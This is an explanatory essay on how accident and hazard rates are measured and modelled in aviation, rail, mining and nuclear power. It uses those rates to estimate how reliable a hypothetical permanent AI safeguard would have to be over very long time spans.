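# How Accident Rates Fall in Mature Safety-Critical Technologies, and What That Implies for a Permanent AI Safeguard

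## Accident rates, hazard rates and the question of a permanent safeguard

An accident rate is the number of accidents, or of deaths in accidents, divided by the amount of activity in which they could have happened. Aviation, railways, mining, dams and nuclear power have decades of accident records, and in most of these industries the rate of fatal accidents or failures has fallen several-fold. Regulators and engineers use the records to decide what to fix next. People who study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence use them to ask how small the chance of failure of a carefully built system can become, and whether it can stay that small permanently.

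A technology is safety-critical if its failure can kill or badly injure people. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), a paper on how dependably AI programs carry out tasks on their own, lists aviation, nuclear power, industrial process control, autonomous vehicles, rail signalling and medical devices among the safety-critical industries, and attributes their methods to decades of operation, accidents and changing regulation. A technology with that history can reasonably be called mature, though autonomous vehicles are too young to fit the description well. Railway signals are safety-critical because one that shows green when it should show red can send a train into the back of another. They are also mature, since railways have used them since the nineteenth century, inspectors have investigated the collisions, and many of those collisions led to new equipment or new rules.

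### Accident rates and exposure

Evans (2002), in *Transportation Safety*, observes that essentially all measures of safety are rates that divide some harm by some indicator of exposure to it. Exposure is the amount of activity during which an accident could have happened, such as the number of flights, train-kilometres or workers employed. Deaths per year is also a rate, with calendar time as the exposure, though people often read it as a plain count.

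An accident rate can rise while deaths fall, if traffic falls faster than deaths. Suppose a railway kills 20 people in one year and 15 a few years later, while its traffic drops from 100 million train-kilometres to 50 million. Deaths have fallen by a quarter, but the accident rate has risen by half, from 0.2 to 0.3 deaths per million train-kilometres. The number of deaths shows how much harm the railway causes, but judging whether running a train has become safer requires the rate.

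Evans also objects to the word "accident" because it suggests fate and seems to excuse whoever was involved, and prefers "crash". That is reasonable for road traffic, but "crash" doesn't describe the failure of a dam or reactor, and "accident" is the usual word in safety records. The word need not imply that nobody could have prevented the event.

### Hazard rates and survival

Engineers use the hazard rate for an object that fails once and is not repaired, unlike an industry, which continues after many accidents. The hazard rate is the chance of failure per unit of time for a system that has not yet failed. Suppose a building has 1,000 identical lamps and 10 of them burn out in the first year. The hazard rate for that year is 10 in 1,000, or 1%. If 20 more burn out in the second year, that year's rate is 20 in the 990 that were still working, or a little over 2%. NIST's *Assessing Product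 Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US standards institute, compares the hazard rate to a speedometer reading, which applies to one instant and may be different a moment later.

In symbols, as IEEE's *Hazard Function*, a reference entry from the engineers' association, sets it out, the hazard rate at time t is

h(t) = f(t) / [1 − F(t)]

where F(t) is the probability that the system has failed by time t and f(t) is the density of failures at that time. The bottom of the fraction is the probability of having survived so far. Adding up (integrating) the hazard rate from the start to time t gives the cumulative hazard, H(t), and the survival probability follows from it:

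S(t) = e^(−H(t))

with e about 2.718. The exponential is less mysterious than it looks. To last a century a system has to get through the first year, and then the second, and so on, so its chance of lasting is a long product of numbers slightly below one. Multiplying many such numbers comes to nearly the same thing as adding up the small yearly risks and putting the total in the exponent.

The simplest case is a constant hazard rate, which corresponds to an exponential distribution of lifetimes, according to IEEE's *Failure Rate*. The cumulative hazard is then the yearly hazard times the number of years, and the chance of survival is e raised to the negative of the cumulative hazard. At a hazard of 1 in 1,000 a year, the cumulative hazard over a century is 0.1, so the system has about a 90% chance of surviving. Over a thousand years, the cumulative hazard is 1 and the chance is about 37%.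 Over ten thousand years, the cumulative hazard is 10 and the chance is about 1 in 22,000.

An engineer who looked after this system for a thirty-year career would have a 97% chance of never seeing it fail, even though it would almost certainly fail within ten thousand years.

Most hazards change over time, and the same sum applies to them. NIST gives the example of a car's fuel pump that runs for 800 hours a year and wears out as it ages. By the handbook's formula, the pump accumulates a hazard of about 0.03 in its first year and about 0.10 in its fifth. The five-year total is 0.35, which gives 70% survival, so about 30% of such pumps fail in that time. Assuming that the hazard stayed at its first-year level would have predicted about half as many failures.

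NIST warns that it is incorrect to speak of hazard rates for a system that people repair and put back to work, because the term applies only to first failures. A repairable system has a rate of occurrence of failures instead, and an industry's accident rate resembles this. After an air crash, investigators look for the cause, airlines change a part or a procedure, and the rest of the fleet keeps flying. These failures are in the record because the industry survived them, and learning from them is a large part of why the accident rate fell. A system whose first failure is also its last cannot be improved in this way.

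### The proposal to guard humanity permanently

The idea that one machine might keep humanity safe permanently is older than today's AI systems. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, used "singleton" to mean a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, able to prevent any threat to its own existence. A friendly superintelligent machine could be one. It might work almost unnoticed, enforcing a few background conditions such as security, and once formed it might remain stable forever. Goertzel (2012), in *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity*, explored a more modest "AI Nanny", only mildly smarter than people but with powers of surveillance, that would hold off vastly superhuman AI either forever or until people better understood how to bring it about.

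At a constant hazard of 1 in 1,000 a year, a Nanny meant to provide a century's delay has about a nine in ten chance of succeeding, but one meant to be permanent is certain to fail eventually.

Will MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) describes one way a guard could last indefinitely. The essay is about how any set of values, good or bad, might become fixed for the very long run. In his scenario, a dominant power writes a constitution and trains an artificial general intelligence (an AI with roughly the full range of human abilities) whose goal is to enforce it. The power gives the AI the means of enforcement, for instance by building all military and police robots to obey the constitution. It stores copies of the AI in many places in case some are destroyed, and periodically reloads the original to check that later versions have not drifted.

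The copies protect against fire and sabotage, and the reloading catches drift. Neither protects against a mistake in the original, because every copy would share it and it would pass the check.

MacAskill adds that the safeguard needn't be permanent from the start. A government that is secure for ten years can use that time to secure the next twenty, and use those twenty to secure another forty, a process the essay calls "lock-in escape velocity". This answers the objection that nobody can plan for a million years at once. But if each period carries the same chance of failure, the safeguard will still fail eventually, even if the periods keep getting longer and the failure comes later.

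A permanent AI safeguard is a hypothetical AI system that protects humanity from catastrophe indefinitely and whose own failure would be irrecoverable. Bostrom identified the reason for the second condition. When one state among many goes wrong, others may overtake it, people may leave, and better ideas may arrive from abroad. These processes play the role in politics that repair plays in technology. With a singleton, everything depends on one agency, and Bostrom notes that these processes would not operate.

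Some people think a permanent AI safeguard is impossible in principle. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks opinions about AI risk into numbered premises, includes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's argument that permanent control of a superintelligence would be a perpetual safety machine, as impossible as a perpetual motion machine. On his view, guaranteeing control would mean writing the most complex software ever made without a single bug, then keeping it bug-free for a hundred years or more while it learns and rewrites itself. Nobody has ever done that with complex software, and an existential catastrophe would leave no chance to try again.

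This seems right as an argument against guaranteed safety, but it is weaker as an argument against a good chance of safety, because a system can contain faults without failing. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes safety engineering as the practice of making a life-critical system act as intended, with minimal harm, even when some of its components fail. The safeguard needs a small total hazard, which doesn't require the unattainable goal of zero bugs. Yampolskiy's point about self-modification is harder to dismiss. If the system keeps changing, a hazard rate measured this century may no longer apply in the next.

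In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues for looking at the total risk over humanity's whole future. Aird (2020), in *What is existential security?*, collects the relevant passages. Ord wants humanity to reach "a place where existential risk is low and stays low", where an existential risk is one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. The risk need not be zero, but a constant risk of 1% per century would give humanity only another hundred centuries on average. Ord therefore asks for a risk that keeps shrinking, so that the total stays within a fixed limit. Aird points out that a constant risk would also work if it were low enough. At 1 in 100 trillion a year, the total over a trillion years is about 1%. Ord and Aird are writing about all threats to humanity together. The same calculation applies to a safeguard on which everything else depends, where the total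 has to include every way the safeguard could fail.

### Why people turn to accident records

No one has observed a permanent safeguard, and for statistical reasons, observing one would teach us little. NIST describes a paradox of reliability analysis in which the more reliable a product is, the harder it is to collect the failures needed to prove its reliability. The precision of an estimate depends on the number of failures and hardly at all on the number of units tested, so a trial in which 5 of 10 units fail is more informative than one in which 2 of 1,000 do. A single safeguard would provide no failure data until it failed, when the information would come too late to be useful.

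AI's own history offers little to fill the gap. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes a statistical way to certify AI systems, notes that AI is moving into work such as emergency response and acute clinical triage, where there is no accident record from which to derive an acceptable failure rate. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) applies to AI a method that the nuclear and aerospace industries use to trace the ways a system could fail and estimate how likely each is. It warns that AI's abilities are advancing so fast that past failures may not reliably predict future ones.

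That leaves the older industries, which have the longest records of how far engineered hazards fall when people work for generations to reduce them. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, finds a fairly new group of papers that draw on the regulation of nuclear power, civil aviation and other high-risk sectors, and describes the group as quite optimistic about building on proven frameworks. In the popular press, a Gizmodo article considers what the AI industry could learn from the airlines. Most of this work borrows practices, such as reporting near misses, which can be useful for AI even if its accident rate never falls as the airlines' did. Forecasting AI's accident rate from the airlines' is a bolder step, because the forecast is useless unless AI's rate follows the same curve.

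The optimistic claim about accident rates is that they fall exponentially, by the same percentage every year, and so halve at regular intervals. Researchers quoted by Fortune (2025) call the decline in the risk of flying "an aerial version of Moore's Law", after the regular doubling of the computing power of chips. If a safeguard's hazard rate fell this way forever, its cumulative hazard would stay below a finite limit, and the safeguard would have a real chance of never failing.

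The opposing claim is that accident rates stop falling at some floor above zero, however much experience accumulates. A low enough floor is as good as zero for an airline passenger, but a permanent safeguard with any such floor will eventually fail, because a constant hazard adds up without limit.

Accident rates may also rise again after a long fall. A rise matters more to a permanent safeguard than to an industry, because cumulative hazard never goes down, and good years after a bad stretch only slow its growth.

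The familiar bathtub curve contains all three shapes. NIST reports that failure rates across a wide variety of mechanical and electronic equipment drop quickly at first, level off for most of the useful life and climb as materials wear out. The curve can't settle which shape applies to a whole industry, because it tracks equipment as it ages, and an industry's record spans years in which new designs keep replacing old ones.

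The first step in judging a safety record is therefore to choose what to count and what to divide it by, because a curve fitted to the wrong ratio measures the wrong thing. The second is to choose a formula for the decline, since formulas that give similar results over fifty years of data can give very different ones over the next thousand. The industries can then be examined in turn: commercial aviation, railways, coal mining and industrial work, large dams, and nuclear power, where severe accidents are so few that the trend itself is in doubt. Comparing countries shows how much of the safety depends on the machine and how much on the people and institutions around it. The next step is to test whether accident rates level off at a floor and to look for cases where they rose again. The last two steps depend on these results. They are to calculate how low a hazard rate would have to be for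 survival over deep time, meaning a million years or more, and to ask how much of what is true of trains and reactors also applies to an AI system that has to work the first time.

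## Choosing what to count and what to divide it by

The main international aviation bodies disagree about how many accidents airliners had in 2025, and even about whether fatal accidents became more or less common. ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, counted 85 accidents (2.2 per million departures), of which 4 were fatal. IATA, the airlines' trade association, counted 51 (1.32 per million flights), of which 8 were fatal. The Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026) has higher counts than either.

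| 2024 → 2025 | ICAO | IATA | Flight Safety Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents | 95 → 85 | 54 → 51 | 140 → 101 |
| Fatal accidents | 10 → 4 | 7 → 8 | 15 → 12 |
| Deaths | 296 → 387 | 244 → 394 (on board only) | 271 → 453 |

Nobody need have miscounted, because the three organisations define an accident differently and cover different kinds of flight.

### Why the 2025 counts differ

Much of the gap in total accidents comes from injuries. The Flight Safety Foundation uses ICAO's definition of an accident, which is any event between boarding and leaving the aircraft in which someone dies or is seriously hurt, or the aircraft is seriously damaged. If a flight attendant breaks an ankle in turbulence, that counts as an accident even if the aircraft is undamaged. IATA counts an event only if someone dies, the aircraft is lost, or the damage exceeds $1 million or 10% of the aircraft's value,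 whichever is lower. Turbulence accounts for 26 of the 101 accidents the Foundation counted.

Mid-air collisions show the difference. ICAO reports four accidents in this category, but only two involved a collision: a regional jet and an Army helicopter hit each other near Washington, and a Boeing 737 hit a weather balloon. The Flight Safety Foundation explains that in the other two, a collision warning led to sharp manoeuvres that seriously injured cabin crew. IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026) lists only the two collisions.

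For fatal accidents, however, IATA's count is higher than ICAO's, at eight to four, because IATA covers more kinds of flight. ICAO's figures are for scheduled flights by aeroplanes over 5,700 kg. IATA uses practically the same weight limit but includes charter and cargo flights. ICAO's four were probably the crashes whose deaths add up to exactly its total of 387: Air India at Ahmedabad (260 deaths, 19 of them on the ground), the Washington collision (67), an Antonov that flew into the ground (48) and a Honduran turboprop that fell into the sea (12). IATA's eight also include a UPS freighter that lost an engine on take-off at Louisville, killing three crew and a dozen people on the ground.

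Definitions also change over time. IATA widened its definition in 2023 to include accidents that kill only people on the ground or in another aircraft, revised it again in 2025, and recalculated earlier years to match. But it has not raised its $1 million damage threshold since 2005. Because of inflation, lighter damage now qualifies, so IATA's record somewhat understates how much safer flying has become.

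Even within one organisation's data, the trend depends on the measure. In ICAO's figures, the fatal accident rate fell about 60%, from 0.27 to 0.11 per million departures, while deaths per billion passengers rose from 65 to 78. The Air India crash caused 67% of the deaths, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Mixed Results* (2026). Without it, there would have been about 26 deaths per billion passengers, and both measures would have improved substantially in 2025. Deaths per billion passengers also isn't quite a passenger's chance of dying, because it includes people killed on the ground.

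The 60% fall could also be due to chance. ICAO counted ten fatal accidents in one year and four in the next, with nearly equal traffic. If the underlying risk had not changed, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 18% of the time. The starting year also matters. ICAO (2025) counted only 66 accidents of all kinds in 2023, so the 85 in 2025 were fewer than in 2024 but more than in 2023.

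### Accidents, fatal accidents or deaths

The total number of accidents is a good guide to the risk of death only if minor and deadly accidents rise and fall together. Counting them all should give a steadier rate, because fatal accidents are now so rare that their rate jumps about from year to year. But when the MIT statistician Arnold Barnett (2007) compared nine measures of air safety in *Measure for Measure*, he found that minor and deadly accidents don't move together. Between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, accidents to US domestic jets more than doubled, while accidents that killed more than half the passengers fell by a factor of eight. Anyone who watched only the total would have concluded that flying was getting much more dangerous.

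Barnett and Alexander Wang compared serious non-fatal accidents with death risk across large US airlines in the Flight Safety Foundation's *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (2000). Airlines with more of these accidents had, if anything, a lower death risk, with a correlation of −0.34 on a scale from −1 to 1. The correlation is weak and comes from a small group of airlines, so it doesn't show that non-fatal accidents protect passengers, but it does undermine the use of total accidents as a stand-in for the risk of death.

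Counting only fatal accidents has a different fault. It gives an accident that kills one of 300 passengers the same weight as one that kills all 300. Barnett and Wang cite the safety report cards that a travellers' association issued in 1997. Under its formula, an airline with 200,000 flights and no fatal accidents scored 100 and received an A. One fatal accident, even if it killed only a single passenger, would have reduced the airline's score to 50 and its grade to an F.

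Counting deaths avoids this but makes the result depend on how full the aircraft was. If a jet hits a mountain and everyone dies, the failure is no worse with 150 passengers than with 50.

For many years Barnett's answer was the death risk per flight: the chance that a passenger who picks a flight at random will not survive it. The formula is

Q = V / N

where N is the number of flights and V is the sum, over all of them, of the fraction of passengers who died. A crash that kills everyone adds 1 to V, and a crash that kills a fifth of the passengers adds 0.2. The large US airlines that Flight Safety Foundation covered had 15 fatal accidents in 1987–1996, but these added up to only 6.63 full losses. Over 44.7 million flights, that is roughly 1 in 6.5 million.

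IATA's "fatality risk" works in much the same way. It nearly tripled in 2025, from 0.06 to 0.17 per million flights, while ICAO's deaths per passenger rose by only a fifth. One reason is that fatality risk counts the crash of the UPS freighter, which had three people aboard, as much as a crash that kills everyone on a full airliner.

Barnett eventually gave up death risk per flight for a related reason, which he said took him 40 years to recognize. In *Airline Safety*, his slides on the decade 2008–2017, the aircraft that had fatal accidents carried an average of 62 passengers, compared with 102 for all scheduled flights. Small aircraft crashed more often, and most passengers were on larger ones, so a randomly chosen flight was more dangerous than the flight of a randomly chosen passenger. For the traditional rich countries, the risk was 1 in 21.6 million per flight but 1 in 28.8 million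 per boarding (passengers killed divided by passengers carried).

In MIT's *Study* (2024), a news release on a later update, Barnett calls deaths per boarding the most "defensible" measure because it reflects what a passenger about to board would want to know. The old objection about full and empty aircraft still applies. Barnett concedes that a few large crashes dominate the death toll so much that statistical tests based on it are nearly useless. Deaths per boarding is therefore a good measure of risk over five or ten years, but a poor guide to whether this year was safer than last.

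A death rate also depends on which deaths are attributed to the activity. The MIT researchers estimate that about 4,760 people worldwide died between March 2020 and December 2022 because of Covid-19 transmission on aircraft, about twelve times the number killed in the 2025 crashes counted by ICAO. They report these deaths separately, which is appropriate for a record of crashes, but a record of all the harm caused by flying should include them.

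The choice of which deaths to count can reverse a safety ranking of two countries' railways. *The economics of railway safety* (Andrew Evans, 2013, not the Evans who wrote *Transportation Safety*) compares deaths per billion train-kilometres in the 2000s. The passenger death rate in the United States was about a third of Great Britain's, at 5.8 against 17.1. When all accidental deaths were counted, including those of trespassers and drivers at level crossings, the American rate was about five times the British one, at 725 against 138. Most American trains carry freight, so fewer passengers are at risk, and American lines have far more level crossings per kilometre.

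Britain also shows how reclassifying deaths can look like progress. In the 1990s, about 260 people a year died on its railways as trespassers or suicides. Officials classed them as trespassers unless a coroner had ruled otherwise, and 49% were classed that way. In the 2000s the total was about the same, but new criteria let the railways class suspected suicides as suicides, and the trespassers' share fell to 18%. Accidental trespasser deaths therefore appeared to fall from about 127 a year to about 45.

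### Per kilometre, per hour or per journey

The US National Transportation Safety Board has published air deaths per passenger-mile, partly to allow comparison with ground travel. Barnett objects that a flight's risk hardly depends on its length, because most fatal accidents begin during take-off, climb, descent or landing. Of the 15 scheduled US domestic jet flights that had fatal accidents between 1987 and 2006, only one was cruising when the emergency began. The 15 flights averaged 626 miles, compared with about 750 for a typical domestic flight.

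So a trip from Montreal to Vancouver with stops in Toronto and Calgary carries about three times the risk of a direct flight, over practically the same distance. Measuring deaths per mile also distorts trends. If the average flight gets 25% longer and the risk per flight stays the same, deaths per mile fall by 20%. Barnett notes that jet flights have slowly been getting longer.

This argument about deaths is less convincing for injuries. Thirty of the 101 accidents the Flight Safety Foundation counted for 2025 happened en route, and the chance of hitting turbulence presumably grows with hours in the air. Someone studying cabin injuries might do better to divide by flying hours.

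Vehicle-kilometres and person-kilometres are also easy to confuse. Leonard Evans gives US figures for 1996 in which airlines had 40.4 deaths per billion vehicle-kilometres and cars 9.5, which makes flying look four times as dangerous. But an airliner carried about 74 people on average and a car fewer than two. Per kilometre travelled by a person, his totals give about 0.5 deaths per billion for airlines and 6.1 for cars. (His table prints 1.0 for airlines, which doesn't match the 380 deaths and 700 billion kilometres behind it.)

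Aircraft and trains are closer in safety, with nearly equal death rates in the EU in 2019. The International Railway Safety Council's *Safety Statistics* gives 0.08 deaths per billion passenger-kilometres for airlines and 0.09 for railways. Its text labels the railway figure as per *train*-kilometre, but that must be a mistake, since Andrew Evans found about 17 passenger deaths per billion train-kilometres in the EU.

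The tie between aircraft and trains disappears when deaths are counted per hour, because an hourly rate is the rate per kilometre multiplied by speed. The European Transport Safety Council's *Transport Safety Performance in the EU* reports 0.25 ferry deaths per 100 million passenger-kilometres and 8 per 100 million passenger-hours, which implies a speed of 32 km/h. If aircraft average 700 km/h and trains 80 km/h, the EU figures become about 56 deaths per billion passenger-hours for aircraft and 7 for trains. An hour in an aircraft is about eight times as dangerous as an hour on a train, though it also takes the passenger much further.

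Trains are again safer per journey, but how much safer is uncertain. According to The Brussels Times' *EU rail travel surges to 8.3 billion journeys, but disparities loom*, those national journeys covered 420 billion kilometres in 2024, or about 51 kilometres each. At 0.09 deaths per billion kilometres, the risk of death is about 1 in 220 million per journey. For a flight of 1,200 kilometres, about the US domestic average, the risk is 1 in 10 million at the EU rate. But MIT puts the risk per boarding in the two safer groups of countries at about 1 in 80 million for 2018–2022. A typical train journey is therefore somewhere between 3 and 20 times as safe as a typical flight.

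None of these comparisons quite fits a traveller choosing between train and plane. If a train's risk grows with distance and an aircraft's doesn't, a 1,000-kilometre rail trip carries a risk of about 1 in 11 million, which is at least as high as the flight's and may be several times higher, but the train is safer for a 100-kilometre trip.

### Per worker, per tonne or per reactor-year

In industry, the number of deaths is usually divided by either the number of people exposed to the danger or the amount they produce. Suppose a coal mine employs 1,000 miners who produce a million tonnes a year, and 2 of them die each year. New machines then allow 500 miners to produce the same amount, and 1 dies each year. Deaths per million tonnes have halved, but each miner still faces a 1 in 500 risk of dying each year. Even if the machines raised each miner's risk by half, so that 3 of the 500 died every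 two years, deaths per tonne would still be down by a quarter.

Deaths per tonne equal deaths per miner divided by tonnes per miner, so a long rise in productivity produces a long fall in deaths per tonne even if the risk to each miner stays the same. Deaths per tonne is still the right measure of how many people die to produce a country's coal, but it can't show whether mining has become a safer job. That requires deaths per miner or, better, per hour worked.

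Nuclear engineers divide by reactor-years. A reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year. If the chance of a severe accident were 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, a reactor running for 40 years would have about a 0.4% chance of one. A world fleet of 400 such reactors would have one every 25 years on average, and doubling the fleet would halve that interval even though no reactor had become less safe. The rate per reactor-year is useful to someone who lives beside one reactor, but a government worried about a severe accident anywhere should count accidents per calendar year across the whole fleet.

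### Per calendar year, for the whole system

A permanent AI safeguard must not fail even once, so the rate that matters is the whole system's chance of failing in a calendar year, regardless of what it does that year or how often. A low failure rate per use can still add up to a high chance of failure per year if the system is used often.

World aviation is the clearest case. IATA reports one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights over 2021–2025, a very low risk for each passenger. But airlines made 38.7 million flights in 2025, so at that rate there would be about seven fatal accidents a year. If accidents occur independently, the chance of a year with none is about 1 in 1,000. IATA counted 1 fatal accident in 2023, 7 in 2024 and 8 in 2025. Even in 2017, an exceptionally safe year, Barnett counted seven deaths among about four billion passengers. To have one fatal accident in a thousand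 years at present traffic, airlines would need to cut the rate per flight about 7,000-fold.

Aviation continues after a crash, but when one failure is too many, the number of uses matters a great deal. Suppose a safeguard made a million decisions a year, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic mistake. Per decision, it would be nearly 200 times as reliable as an airline is per flight. Its yearly hazard would still be 1 in 1,000, far too high for a system meant to be permanent. If the number of decisions grew by 3% a year, the hazard would double in about 23 years, even if the risk per decision stayed the same.

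That calculation assumes the decisions are independent, but decisions made by copies of one AI system probably would not be. If mistakes come in clusters, the same average rate means fewer years with any mistake, which helps. But an average measured in ordinary conditions may leave out the rare conditions in which every copy goes wrong together, and the true hazard could then be much higher than calculated.

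For any published rate, then, it is worth asking:

- Which events qualify, and did the definition or the reporting change during the period?
- Whose deaths count: passengers, staff, people on the ground, trespassers?
- Does the danger really grow with the denominator, as it does with a miner's hours and mostly doesn't with a flight's miles?
- Could the denominator have grown for reasons unrelated to safety, such as longer flights or better machines?
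- How many events lie behind the rate, and does the trend survive a different starting year or the removal of the worst accident?
- How many failures a year does the rate imply for the whole system, and how many could it survive?

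## Fitting a curve to a falling accident rate

People fit a curve to an accident record to summarise it and to forecast future rates. Almost any smooth falling curve is good enough for the summary, but a long forecast depends heavily on the choice of curve.

### The candidate curves

The simplest candidate is exponential decline, a fall by the same percentage every year:

rate = r₀ · e^(−ct)

where r₀ is the starting rate, t is the number of years since the start and c is the speed of the decline. The halving time is 0.693/c, so a rate with c = 0.07 halves about every ten years. The formula assumes that progress depends on the calendar. Each year's inventions and rules remove the same fraction of the remaining risk, whether the industry was busy or idle.

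A power law ties progress to experience instead. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright noticed that the labour needed to build an aircraft fell by the same fraction each time the total number built doubled. For accidents, Wright's formula becomes

rate = a · E^(−b)

where E is accumulated experience, such as all the flights ever made, a sets the scale, and b is the steepness of the decline. With b = 0.5, each doubling of experience cuts the rate by 29%. Doublings come quickly to a young industry and slowly to an old one, so unless activity keeps growing, each halving of the rate takes longer than the last.

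Reliability engineers call the same shape the Duane model. According to the Safety and Reliability Society, Duane's data came from equipment such as hydro-mechanical devices, aircraft generators and a jet engine. The cumulative failure rate (total failures divided by total test hours) fell in a straight line when plotted against test time on logarithmic scales. NIST's *Power law (Duane) model* gives 0.3 to 0.6 as the typical slope during a programme of testing and repair. A slope of 0.3 suggests an inexperienced team or a poorly understood system, and 0.6 is close to the best anyone achieves.

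In a worked example from NIST, a system fails eight times in 1,500 hours of testing, after 33, 76, 145, 347, 555, 811, 1,212 and 1,499 hours. The cumulative failure rate falls from one in 33 hours to one in 187, and a straight line through the eight points on logarithmic axes has a slope of about 0.49. The current failure rate is lower than the cumulative rate, which still includes the more frequent early failures. Under the power law, the current rate is about half the cumulative rate, or one failure in 370 hours.

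Romney Duffey, a nuclear engineer, and John Saull, an airworthiness specialist, propose an exponential decline that stops at a floor:

rate = floor + (start − floor) · e^(−k · experience)

Only the part of the rate above the floor shrinks. If the rate starts at 100 and the floor is 10, the excess of 90 halves repeatedly, so the rate falls to 55, 32.5 and then about 21, approaching 10. Duffey (2009) bases the formula on a "learning hypothesis" that the error rate falls at a speed proportional to the error rate itself. That hypothesis alone implies an exponential decline to zero, so the floor is a separate assumption that needs support from the data.

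The same learning process can produce all of these shapes. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (Novikov, 2026) models a learner that meets situations at random and masters each kind by encountering it. Suppose an industry faces 100 equally common kinds of danger and learns to handle each one the first time it occurs. After 100 encounters, about 37% of the kinds are still unfamiliar, and after 200 about 13% are, so the decline is exponential. If a few dangers are common and many are rare, the industry soon masters the common ones but keeps meeting rare ones for the first time, and the decline follows a power law. If the industry sometimes forgets what it has learned, the accident rate settles at a floor where learning and forgetting balance.

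A mature industry has presumably already dealt with its common dangers, which is a reason to expect its progress to slow. But Novikov also shows that different mechanisms can produce curves of the same shape, so we can't tell from a good fit why a rate is falling or whether the cause will last.

Bishop and Bloomfield (1996), in *A conservative theory for long-term reliability-growth prediction [of software]*, derived a formula for software's worst-case failure rate that requires no failure record, only the number of faults in a program and the time it has been in use. Nobody knows how often an undiscovered fault would cause a failure. But a fault that causes frequent failures will probably be found and fixed early, and one that almost never causes a failure does little harm if it remains, so the worst fault is one that causes failures at a rate somewhere in between.

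Bishop and Bloomfield (2002), in *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects*, set out the calculation. A fault that causes failures at rate λ survives T hours of use with probability e^(−λT), so on average it contributes λ · e^(−λT) to the program's later failure rate. That product is largest when λ = 1/T, where it equals 1/(e·T). For N faults, then,

expected failure rate ≤ N / (e · T)

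A program that started with 10 faults and has run for 1,000 hours should fail, on average, no more than once every 272 hours. Doubling the time in use halves this maximum failure rate, so the maximum follows a power law with b = 1.

The bound is reassuring for ordinary software but discouraging for software that must almost never fail. To guarantee at most one failure per billion hours, a program with a single fault would have to run for about 370 million hours, or 42,000 years. The true rate may be far lower, but the bound can't show it. A more hopeful result applies to small programs. If a program has a 90% chance of containing no dangerous fault, it has at least a 90% chance of never failing, however long it runs.

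This assumes that the program's conditions of use stay the same and that every failure leads immediately to a perfect repair. If each fault causes three failures before anyone fixes it, the bound is three times as high. If the conditions change, a fault that was harmless for years may start causing failures every week, and the hours already logged are then poor evidence of how often the program will fail.

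### Barnett's series, worked through

Barnett's estimates of the worldwide risk of death per boarding are good for practising curve fitting because they use the same measure for half a century. They include deliberate attacks as well as accidents. The six values in the table come from MIT, and the last three columns are calculated from them.

| Period | Midpoint | Risk per boarding | Improvement | Fall per year | Halving time |
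|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1968–77 | 1973 | 1 in 350,000 | | | |
| 1978–87 | 1983 | 1 in 750,000 | 2.1-fold | 7.3% | 9.1 years |
| 1988–97 | 1993 | 1 in 1.3 million | 1.7-fold | 5.4% | 12.6 years |
| 1998–2007 | 2003 | 1 in 2.7 million | 2.1-fold | 7.0% | 9.5 years |
| 2008–17 | 2013 | 1 in 7.9 million | 2.9-fold | 10.2% | 6.5 years |
| 2018–22 | mid-2020 | 1 in 13.7 million | 1.7-fold | 7.1% | 9.4 years |

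The quickest fit uses only the first and last periods. The risk fell 39-fold (13.7 million divided by 350,000) between their midpoints, which are 47.5 years apart. The natural logarithm of 39 is about 3.67, and dividing by 47.5 gives c = 0.077. At that rate, the risk falls 7.4% a year and halves every nine years. Barnett's summary, a halving every decade, slightly understates the decline, since it would have produced only a 27-fold fall.

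A fit to the first and last points ignores the four between them. Fitting a straight line to all six points on a logarithmic scale, where a 10% error counts the same in every period, also gives a decline of 7.4% a year. The risk was furthest from the line in 1998–2007, when it was 21% above it.

The pace of improvement varied, but there was no lasting slowdown. The smallest improvement over the previous decade came in 1988–97 and the largest in 2008–17, which MIT put at nearly a factor of three. The improvement in the last row looks small only because it covers 7.5 years. Gallagher's *Steady Improvement* (2024), a reprinted article on Barnett's latest paper, likewise reports that the yearly percentage decline did not shrink as the risk fell. Barnett's figures don't explain how technology and training produced the decline, which is a subject for the history of commercial aviation.

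A power law in elapsed time fits worse. If years are counted from 1950, a somewhat arbitrary start for mass air travel, the best-fitting power law is off by up to 49%. The actual risk was well above the curve in the 1990s and 30% below it by 2018–22, because under a power law each halving takes longer than the last, and the actual halvings did not slow down this way. An earlier starting date would improve the fit, but only because a short stretch of a power law far from its start looks almost exponential.

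If the exponential continues for a century, the risk falls more than 2,000-fold, to about 1 in 30 billion per boarding. Under the power law, it falls 17-fold, to about 1 in 240 million. The exponential fits the six data points from the past half-century better, but they provide almost no evidence about which formula will be right in 2120.

Even if the exponential is the right formula, its slope is uncertain. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, give the expected squared error of a forecast made by extending a past trend, measured in logarithms, as

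K² · (τ + τ²/m)

where K is the typical scatter of past changes around their average, τ is the number of periods ahead and m is the number of past changes used. The τ term comes from future surprises, which partly cancel. The τ²/m term comes from having misjudged the slope, an error that grows with every step. For the four full decades of change in Barnett's series, K is about 0.22. A forecast one decade ahead then has a typical error of about 27%, and a forecast a century ahead is typically off by a factor of 3.6. That is a lot, but it is small beside the 130-fold gap between the exponential and the power law. For long forecasts, the choice of formula matters much more than the noise in the data.

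### Time or experience

A steady yearly decline seems to show that progress depends on time. It doesn't, because in a growing industry experience also rises steadily. Sahal pointed this out in 1979. If experience grows exponentially, so that E = E₀ · e^(gt), the power law becomes

rate = a · E₀^(−b) · e^(−bgt)

which is an exponential decline in time, with c = b · g. Suppose that the total number of boardings in history grows by 8% a year and that the risk halves each time that total doubles (b = 1). The risk then falls by 7.4% a year, exactly as in Barnett's series, even though time itself contributes nothing.

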